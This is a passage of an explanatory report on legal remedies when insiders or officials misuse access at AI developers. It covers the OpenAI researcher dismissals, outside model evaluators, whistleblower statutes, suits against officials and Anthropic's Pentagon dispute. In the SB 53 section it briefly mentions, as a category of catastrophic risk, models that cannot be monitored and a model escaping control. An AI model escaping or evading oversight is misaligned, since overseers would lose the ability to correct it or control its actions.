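Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she asked it to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't. The executive's inbox and her own appeared as one, and she says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it did object to. If Wang's account is right, she still had access to the executive's email because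 OpenAI failed to apply least privilege.

#### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI could have had good reason to lose trust in the researchers even without proof of a leak. Korbak, at least, had used an unapproved app during a sensitive inquiry, and some of the chats with the man OpenAI suspected had been set to delete automatically. A company also can't easily explain which secret someone mishandled without revealing it, and a detailed public accusation could lead to a defamation suit.

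The researchers also have good points. OpenAI had assigned one of them to talk to METR, and the phrase "clear policies" is hard to reconcile with their account that the rules changed during the inquiry. They say none of the three received a written explanation. Korbak called disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is fair, but neither side can now produce the deleted messages to prove its case.

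OpenAI's record affects how people interpret its silence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi thought most outside commentators believed the researchers because of that record, but acknowledged that the company might have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, which rule this broke or what the further breach of trust was. The researchers mention a rumor that one of them had shared a memo meant for the board, and say OpenAI never raised it with them. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source.

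Whether OpenAI misused its power to monitor staff depends on the purpose of the investigation. If the company was trying to find a leaker, asking to see the phones was harsh but within that purpose. If executives used the leak as an excuse to remove three critics, that was misuse. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which happened. Purpose also matters under California law, which generally bars employers from requiring employees to show their personal messages but allows requests for messages reasonably relevant to a misconduct investigation. The employer may use those messages only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

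### What happened after the dismissals

The twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI in a letter sent on October 29 what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked the company to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and requested answers by November 13. OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply.

Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to give outside evaluators less access. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On November 16, the company announced agreements under which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside. OpenAI therefore went ahead with the plan, but the access is considerably narrower than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat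 Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. All three dismissed researchers agreed with that conclusion.

The terms of Apollo's work with OpenAI may suit a technical assessment, but they don't give a confidential channel to an employee who is nervous about reporting misuse. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and calls the program a start.

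A new dispute began in early December, when Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, complained publicly that OpenAI had limited the whole assessment to part of the training of one model. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial offer. Chen said the assessors could examine the company's largest training run of its kind so far and ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

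### Whom the law protects

Most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't one the law forbids. The law forbids retaliation for certain reports, but no single law covers every insider, every kind of misuse and every person or agency an insider might report to.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
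| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues who can investigate | Court order against the developer; attorney's fees |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees generally | A breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | Damages, attorney's fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
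| New York Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | An employer's breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors or public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, attorney's fees; sometimes punitive damages |
| SEC rule 21F-17 | Anyone | A possible breach of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC can penalize whoever obstructs the report |
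| Federal trade-secret immunity | Individuals, including contractors | A suspected breach of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but not from dismissal |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and others | A breach of EU law in listed fields, including data protection and the AI Act | The company's channel or an authority; the public in limited cases | Compensation and other remedies under national law |

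Employees generally don't have to prove that the law was broken to qualify for these protections, because a reasonable belief is enough. Apart from the EU directive, the protections generally don't cover someone who goes to a journalist. METR doesn't count as a government authority under them, so an employee who shares secrets with it is protected only if the company has allowed the disclosure.

#### California

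SB 53 is the only law in the table written specifically for AI developers, but critics consider its whistleblower protections weak. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Earlier versions also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks the law covers.

Sayidali and colleagues object to the high threshold for catastrophic risk, which only mass casualties or enormous damage would meet. But SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the law itself, for instance by ignoring its own published framework. That could help an employee who sees an executive bypass a promised control on model weights. It wouldn't help the reviewer's colleague, because reading an ex-husband's chats doesn't meet that threshold and usually doesn't breach the framework.

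The law usefully requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and to update them monthly on the investigation of their reports. The company must normally pass these reports to its officers and directors each quarter, but not to an officer or director accused in the report.

Section 1102.5 is more useful for everyday misuse because it covers employees in any job and reports of a breach of any law. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeals court held that the section protects employees who report illegal conduct by either their employer or a coworker. In 2023, the state's supreme court held that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knew about the violation. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal.

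The employee must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. SB 53 uses the same test. Under section 1102.5, a court also presumes retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days of the report, though the company can rebut the presumption.

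SB 53 probably covered the three OpenAI researchers, since they worked on safety. Their internal warnings about models that nobody can monitor might count as reports of a catastrophic risk, which includes a model escaping control, but their messages to Greenblatt almost certainly would not. A court would therefore have to decide whether the warnings or the messages led to the dismissals, and OpenAI would have to give evidence about its reasons, which it has kept private. The researchers do not seem to have sued by early December 2026.

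#### New York and federal law

New York's section 740 is broader than SB 53 in two ways. It covers individual contractors, and it protects a warning about a danger to public health or safety even if no law forbids the conduct. But before going to a public body, a worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions such as when this would lead to the destruction of evidence. Whistleblowers can report through the state attorney general's online portal, but their protection against retaliation comes from section 740. The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, does not seem to add whistleblower protections.

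An SEC rule forbids anyone to obstruct a report to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could have discouraged such reports. A developer that hid a serious security failure from investors might be breaking securities law, but the SEC would probably have no reason to investigate a reviewer who snoops on one user.

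An engineer may have to describe confidential code to show that an executive ordered an illegal change. Trade-secret immunity means the company can't win a trade-secret claim over that disclosure if she makes it in confidence to a government official or her lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. She could still lose her job unless another law protects her, and the immunity doesn't excuse breaking into files to get the evidence.

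Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap in federal law. It would protect private-sector workers who reasonably believe that AI poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has long used this standard for government employees. The bill would also stop companies from using agreements signed before a dispute to force it into arbitration.

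Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still pending in November 2026. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals seems to have become law by the end of November.

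#### The European Union

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, starting August 2, 2026. The directive already covered breaches of data-protection law, so it can protect workers who report snooping as well as those who report unsafe models. If a worker reports a breach and then suffers a disadvantage, the employer has to prove that the two are unconnected.

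The directive lets whistleblowers go public if the authorities don't act in time, or if the whistleblower reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. No American law in the table protects public disclosure as broadly. Because the directive works through the laws of member states, it offers the most protection to people who work in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco could report a breach to the EU's AI Office, which has had an online tool for this since November 2025, but might find it hard to use European law against an American employer.

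### Two reports compared

Suppose an employee sees a colleague reading an acquaintance's chats and tells her manager. At another developer, a contractor hears an executive ordering a hidden change that makes a model favor the executive's other company, and tells a government agency. Neither has copied any files. The table gives the likely result in each case if the employer then punishes the person who reported the misuse.

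| Law | Employee reports snooping | Contractor reports a hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably no protection, because the harm isn't catastrophic | No protection, because contractors aren't covered |
| Section 1102.5 | Probably protected if she reasonably believes the snooping is illegal | Doubtful; an independent contractor isn't an employee |
| New York section 740 | Uncertain, because a lone colleague's snooping may not be the employer's practice | Possibly protected if he works for himself and reasonably believes the change is illegal |
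| SEC rule | Probably irrelevant | Relevant only if the change deceives investors and he reports it to the SEC |
| Trade-secret immunity | Doesn't cover a report to a manager | Covers a confidential report of suspected illegality, but doesn't save his contract |
| EU directive | Probably protected if she works in the EU | Protected if he works in the EU and reasonably believes the change breaches a covered law |
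| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Doubtful, because a single case of snooping poses little public danger | Doubtful unless the change is dangerous or breaks federal law |

The contractor is in a worse position, even though the executive's order may affect millions of users. If a vendor employs him, section 1102.5 protects him against the vendor, but the developer could ask the vendor to take him off the project. He would then have to argue that the developer was also his employer.

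Contracts between developers and their contractors could help. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Schatz's office points out that the company's code of conduct for suppliers requires them to forbid retaliation and provide whistleblower channels, and asks whether OpenAI follows the same practices itself. The code helps a contractor only if the developer enforces it, which in this case would mean going against its own executive's wishes.

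Laws that protect only reports of illegal conduct may also fail to protect someone who reports the hidden change, since slanting a model may be lawful. A law that protected reports of any serious departure from a company's published rules would cover this kind of misuse better.

### The case for confidentiality

Broader protection has risks. AI developers hold secrets that foreign governments and competitors want, and UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that OpenAI staff feared outsiders might easily get them. Someone who leaks a model's design to prove that the model is unsafe also helps others build it. Reporting snooping can also harm users, because an employee who copies their chats as evidence gives more people a chance to read them.

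A right to reveal anything the employee considers dangerous would be too broad. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter calling for slower development, so many of them presumably think AI development as a whole is dangerous. If each could publish any secret that supported this view, the companies could keep very little confidential.

These are good reasons to limit who receives a secret, but weaker reasons to punish someone for reporting confidentially to a regulator. The regulator needs enough security to protect the information and enough expertise to understand it. Clear rules would also help employees who talk to evaluators. When Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR's staff "employee-like access", it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Something important may fall within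 those categories, but employees at least know what they can share. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for such rules, and the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

### California's rules on AI at work

New rules in California may give employees some protection from automated monitoring. The state's consumer privacy act covers employees as well as customers, and its regulations on automated decisions took effect on January 1, 2026. Employers that use software to make decisions such as dismissals without real human involvement have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They will have to tell employees before using the software, explain on request how it reached its result, and generally let employees either opt out or appeal to a person.

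The regulations also require a risk assessment before a company uses automated processing to infer things such as an employee's reliability or behavior from systematic observation. For monitoring that began before 2026, the company has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. The assessment could force the company to consider how a tool for finding leakers might be used against critics, though the company carries it out itself.

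The rules on decisions probably don't cover a tool like OpenAI's if it only suggests names and a person properly investigates them. Employees can ask for the personal information their employer holds about them, which might include the tool's output, but exceptions for security and trade secrets could let the company withhold the most useful parts. Separate civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data for four years from automated systems that help make employment decisions. If a leak-hunting tool counts as such a system, an employee who sues over her dismissal might find out why it named her.

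## What remedies exist when the misuser is a public official?

Government officials have some of the same powers as a developer's own staff, because developers share unreleased models, safety reports and users' records with them. An official could pass a model's secrets to a competitor or look up a critic's chats. The victim may be unable to sue, because governments and their employees are immune from many lawsuits. No court in the United States, Britain or the EU seems to have decided a case about an official who misused access to an AI developer, so judges would have to reason from cases about mail, medicines and telephones.

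### How officials get access

Government testers have the deepest access. In the United States, most of them work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

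The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order calls for protection against "insider-risk", so its drafters evidently saw that officials could be insiders too. But it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government or its employees. Outsiders can't easily judge the protections because many details of the process remain confidential, as Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says developers have limited ability to challenge a finding that the scheme covers their model, since the record is classified.

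The testers may come under political pressure. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while supporters think it could bring the center more money and attention. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the center had no permanent legal basis in May. Its testers' duties therefore come mainly from agreements with developers and general laws on federal employees.

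Regulators such as California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office see AI developers' confidential reports more often than they see the developers' models. A leak of those reports could help a thief or expose the employee who reported a problem.

Police and other agencies that ask for users' recent conversations normally need a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, if the Act covers chatbots. But a provider may choose to hand over messages without one if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A police officer could invent such an emergency to get a former partner's chats.

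The White House announcements of September 29, 2026, don't seem to have given officials any new access. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord in which six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The auditors would be private insiders, not officials. The accord isn't legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) points out. One of the two executive orders from the same day told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the other concerned a government website.

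### Suing a federal official personally

Congress has never passed a general law that lets people sue federal officials for damages over constitutional violations. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court nevertheless let a man sue for damages after federal agents searched his home without a warrant. It allowed two more kinds of claim, the last in 1980, and has refused every new kind since.

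*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) shows how little room remains to sue federal officials for damages directly under the Constitution. Robert Boule, who ran an inn beside the Canadian border, alleged that a Border Patrol agent threw him to the ground and, when he complained, prompted the tax authorities to audit him. The Supreme Court rejected the force claim 6–3 and the retaliation claim unanimously. It held that judges must refuse a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to create one. It also counted the Border Patrol's internal complaints process as an adequate alternative, although Boule had no right to take part in it.

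A user who brought a claim of this kind against a federal tester for reading their chats would almost certainly lose. So would a developer that sued an official for punishing it for criticizing the government.

Under the Westfall Act of 1988, an ordinary privacy claim against the official proceeds against the United States instead if he was acting within the scope of his job. If he was snooping for private reasons, he can be sued like anyone else, but the government generally doesn't pay. As in the *Morrisons* case, the victim is then left with the defendant who has the least money.

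### Claims against the federal government

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for wrongs that its employees commit at work, if a private person would be liable under state law. The best precedent is *Birnbaum v. United States* (1978), a case about the CIA secretly opening letters between Americans and people in the Soviet Union. A federal appeals court upheld awards of $1,000 to each of three plaintiffs.

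The Act has large exceptions. One protects discretionary decisions based on policy, such as how many testers to employ or how to divide a security budget. It doesn't protect an employee who breaks a mandatory rule, so specific government rules on access help developers and users. Other exceptions cover most claims for defamation, deceit and interference with contracts. The Act also excludes independent contractors, who may do some of the testing. Claimants must first apply to the agency, and they can't get punitive damages or a jury.

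A separate provision lets people sue the United States for willful violations of the Stored Communications Act. A court may award actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater. The $10,000 minimum is ten times the minimum against a private defendant. If an agency unlawfully obtained the chats of 200 users, they could together claim $2 million. These claims could also fail, because it is uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots and because it exempts access authorized by the provider.

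The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies do with their own records about citizens and permanent residents, if the agency retrieves those records by a person's name or another identifier. The Act could cover a chat that the FBI files under the user's name, though law enforcement agencies can exempt many files. It would not cover a chat that a tester reads on the developer's computers.

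Even a user with a valid Privacy Act claim may recover no damages. The violation must be intentional or willful, and in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court limited damages to economic loss. The pilot in that case sued for emotional distress after the government shared medical records revealing that he had HIV. He lost, as would a user who was humiliated but lost no money.

### When an official leaks a developer's secrets

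Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, it is a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets learned on the job without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee must be removed from the job. A CAISI tester who told a competitor how an unreleased model works would fit the offense well.

The statute punishes disclosure but not private use, so it may not cover a tester who bets on a launch date. The Commodity Exchange Act partly fills this gap by forbidding federal employees to use nonpublic information from their work to trade certain contracts for personal gain.

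The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue to enforce section 1905, but that they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. This helps a developer only if it learns of the decision in time to challenge it before the release.

If a federal official leaks a developer's trade secrets, the developer may be able to sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Food and Drug Administration once posted a drug company's manufacturing secrets on its website. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a federal appeals court let the company's claim go ahead because the agency had no discretion to publish trade secrets.

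A developer might also argue that the government has taken its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's secrets confidential and then discloses or uses them. The government owed nothing for data submitted when the law made no such promise. A developer's claim could therefore depend heavily on the confidentiality terms it obtains before handing over a model. The argument is weaker when an official leaks secrets on their own, because courts generally require that the government authorized the act.

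### State officials and qualified immunity

People can sue state and local officials for damages under section 1983, a federal civil rights law that isn't subject to the limits on *Bivens* claims. The plaintiff has to show that someone acting with state authority violated a federal right. A police officer who tricked a developer into sending him a user's chats might have violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. An employee of California's emergency office who leaked a developer's risk summary might have broken only state law, which isn't enough for a section 1983 claim.

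The official can then claim qualified immunity. He is liable only if the right was so clearly established that any reasonable official would have known he was violating it, which usually means a court has already held similar conduct unlawful. No appeals court seems to have decided how far the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot conversations, so the first few officials to misuse them may well avoid liability. States can't be sued under section 1983, and cities can be sued only if their own policy or custom caused the violation.

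### When a company's employee acts for the state

The Constitution generally doesn't restrict private companies. A reviewer who reads a flagged chat under OpenAI's rules and decides to call the police is acting privately, so the user has no Fourth Amendment claim over her reading it. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the state is responsible for a private decision if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice counts as the state's.

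If a detective asks a reviewer at an AI developer to pull one user's chats and she does so without a warrant, courts would probably treat her as the government's agent. The user could try to keep the chats out of a criminal trial and, if the detective worked for a city or state, sue both of them under section 1983. The reviewer might have less protection than the detective, because the Supreme Court held in *Wyatt v. Cole* (1992) that private people who work with officials can't always claim qualified immunity.

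The police might need a warrant to read a chat that an AI developer's software flagged and forwarded without human review. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's email attachments to known images of child abuse and reported them, although no employee had opened the files. The Ninth Circuit held that investigators needed a warrant to look at them. If courts apply the same reasoning to chats, the outcome of a criminal case could depend on whether an employee read the chat before the developer forwarded it.

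After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, some people proposed a law requiring developers to report violent threats. Such a law wouldn't necessarily make reviewers state agents. Online companies must report child abuse images they find, but courts have mostly still treated them as private actors because the law doesn't require them to search for the images. A duty to search every conversation would be much harder to defend.

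### When pressure on a company becomes unlawful

Officials can misuse a developer's powers without having access themselves if they get the developer to act for them, for example to close a critic's account or change how a model describes a politician. They may try to persuade a company but may not use threats to suppress speech they dislike.

The Supreme Court applied this rule unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had told insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. Factors judges consider in identifying coercion include the official's tone, power over the company and any mention of consequences. The same department will supervise AI developers under New York's RAISE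 Act, so the precedent may soon matter to them.

The NRA's success did not lead to damages. In July 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity because earlier cases had not made it clear enough that this kind of pressure, aimed at business dealings and not directly at speech, was illegal.

Suing officials over this kind of pressure is harder for users than for companies. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to seek an injunction. They had to link a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to the removal of their own posts, and to show that it was likely to happen again. The link was hard to prove because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts. A ChatGPT user whose account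 OpenAI closed after a call from a federal official would have the same difficulty, and would first have to learn of the call.

Much official pressure never reaches a court. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed itself in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Such a request isn't necessarily unlawful, but a developer that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse it.

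### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Plaintiffs can often get a court order against federal officials more easily than they can get money. The Administrative Procedure Act allows suits over unlawful agency action as long as the plaintiff doesn't seek damages, and qualified immunity doesn't block an injunction. The main example involving an AI developer is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though it concerns retaliation rather than misuse of access to a model.

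The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026, the government labeled the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27, less than six months after it sued. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had failed to give it a hearing first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had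 also continued to negotiate with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which made the stated fear of sabotage hard to believe. Lin found that a declaration, cancellation of the unlawful actions and an injunction were appropriate remedies.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorized. The majority said the definition of a supply chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes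 her view that the statute doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The Pentagon can therefore still remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once to create risks for everyone involved. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely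 because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The court does not seem to have answered the request by early December.

Even a complete victory would probably not repay Anthropic for the business it lost in the meantime. The company had warned of canceled contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Anthropic could at least challenge a continuing ban, but a user whose chats an official read once usually can't get even an injunction without showing that it will happen again.

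### Britain: misfeasance and misconduct

In English law, a person harmed by a public officer's abuse of power can sue for misfeasance in public office. Under *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England* (2000), the claimant must show that the officer acted in bad faith, so an honest mistake isn't enough, even if it causes serious harm. Bad faith means that the officer either meant to injure someone, or knew or recklessly ignored that the act was unlawful and would probably cause injury.

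A tester at the AI Security Institute who sold details of an unreleased model would fit this definition, and the developer could prove a financial loss. A user whom an official had snooped on would have a weaker claim. In *Watkins v Home Office* (2006), prison officers had opened a prisoner's legal letters in bad faith, but the House of Lords rejected his claim because he had suffered no financial loss or physical or psychiatric injury. The user would do better to sue the public body under data protection law, which covers distress, or under the Human Rights Act for breach of the right to privacy. Courts award damages under the Human Rights Act only where they consider them necessary, and a claimant normally has one year to sue under it.

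Officials can also commit the common-law crime of misconduct in public office, which requires willful misconduct serious enough to abuse the public's trust. Its maximum sentence is life imprisonment, but its boundaries are vague. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which the government introduced in September 2025, would replace it with statutory offenses. One covers officials who use their position in a seriously improper way to benefit themselves or others, or to harm someone. Reading an ex-partner's chats might qualify even if the official's login allowed it, because the offense depends on how officials use their position, not on whether they were authorized to access the computer. The common-law crime still applies to anything done before the new offenses take effect.

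### The European Union: confidentiality and compensation

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, and national authorities to keep what they learn confidential. It specifically protects trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act doesn't set damages for a breach, but the EU's founding treaties require the EU to compensate people for harm that its institutions or staff cause in their work. The claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, and a direct link between the breach and the damage. EU staff are generally immune from personal lawsuits over official acts, so the claim is against the EU itself. National officials fall under their own country's law.

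*Adams v Commission* (1985) shows the risk of reporting in confidence. Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, had secretly told the European Commission about the company's illegal pricing practices. The Commission later gave the company copies of documents that helped it identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. The Court of Justice held the Commission liable for failing to protect his identity and for not warning him of the danger. It halved his compensation because he had also been careless.

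Europol, the EU's police agency, extracted data from the phones of Marián Kočner, a Slovak businessman under investigation for murder, and his intimate chats with his girlfriend then appeared in the press. In March 2024 the Court of Justice awarded him €2,000. He did not have to prove whether Europol or the Slovak authorities had leaked the chats, because the regulation governing Europol makes them jointly liable for unlawful data processing when they work together. The AI Act contains no such rule, so a developer whose confidential report had passed through several authorities might have to prove which of them leaked it.
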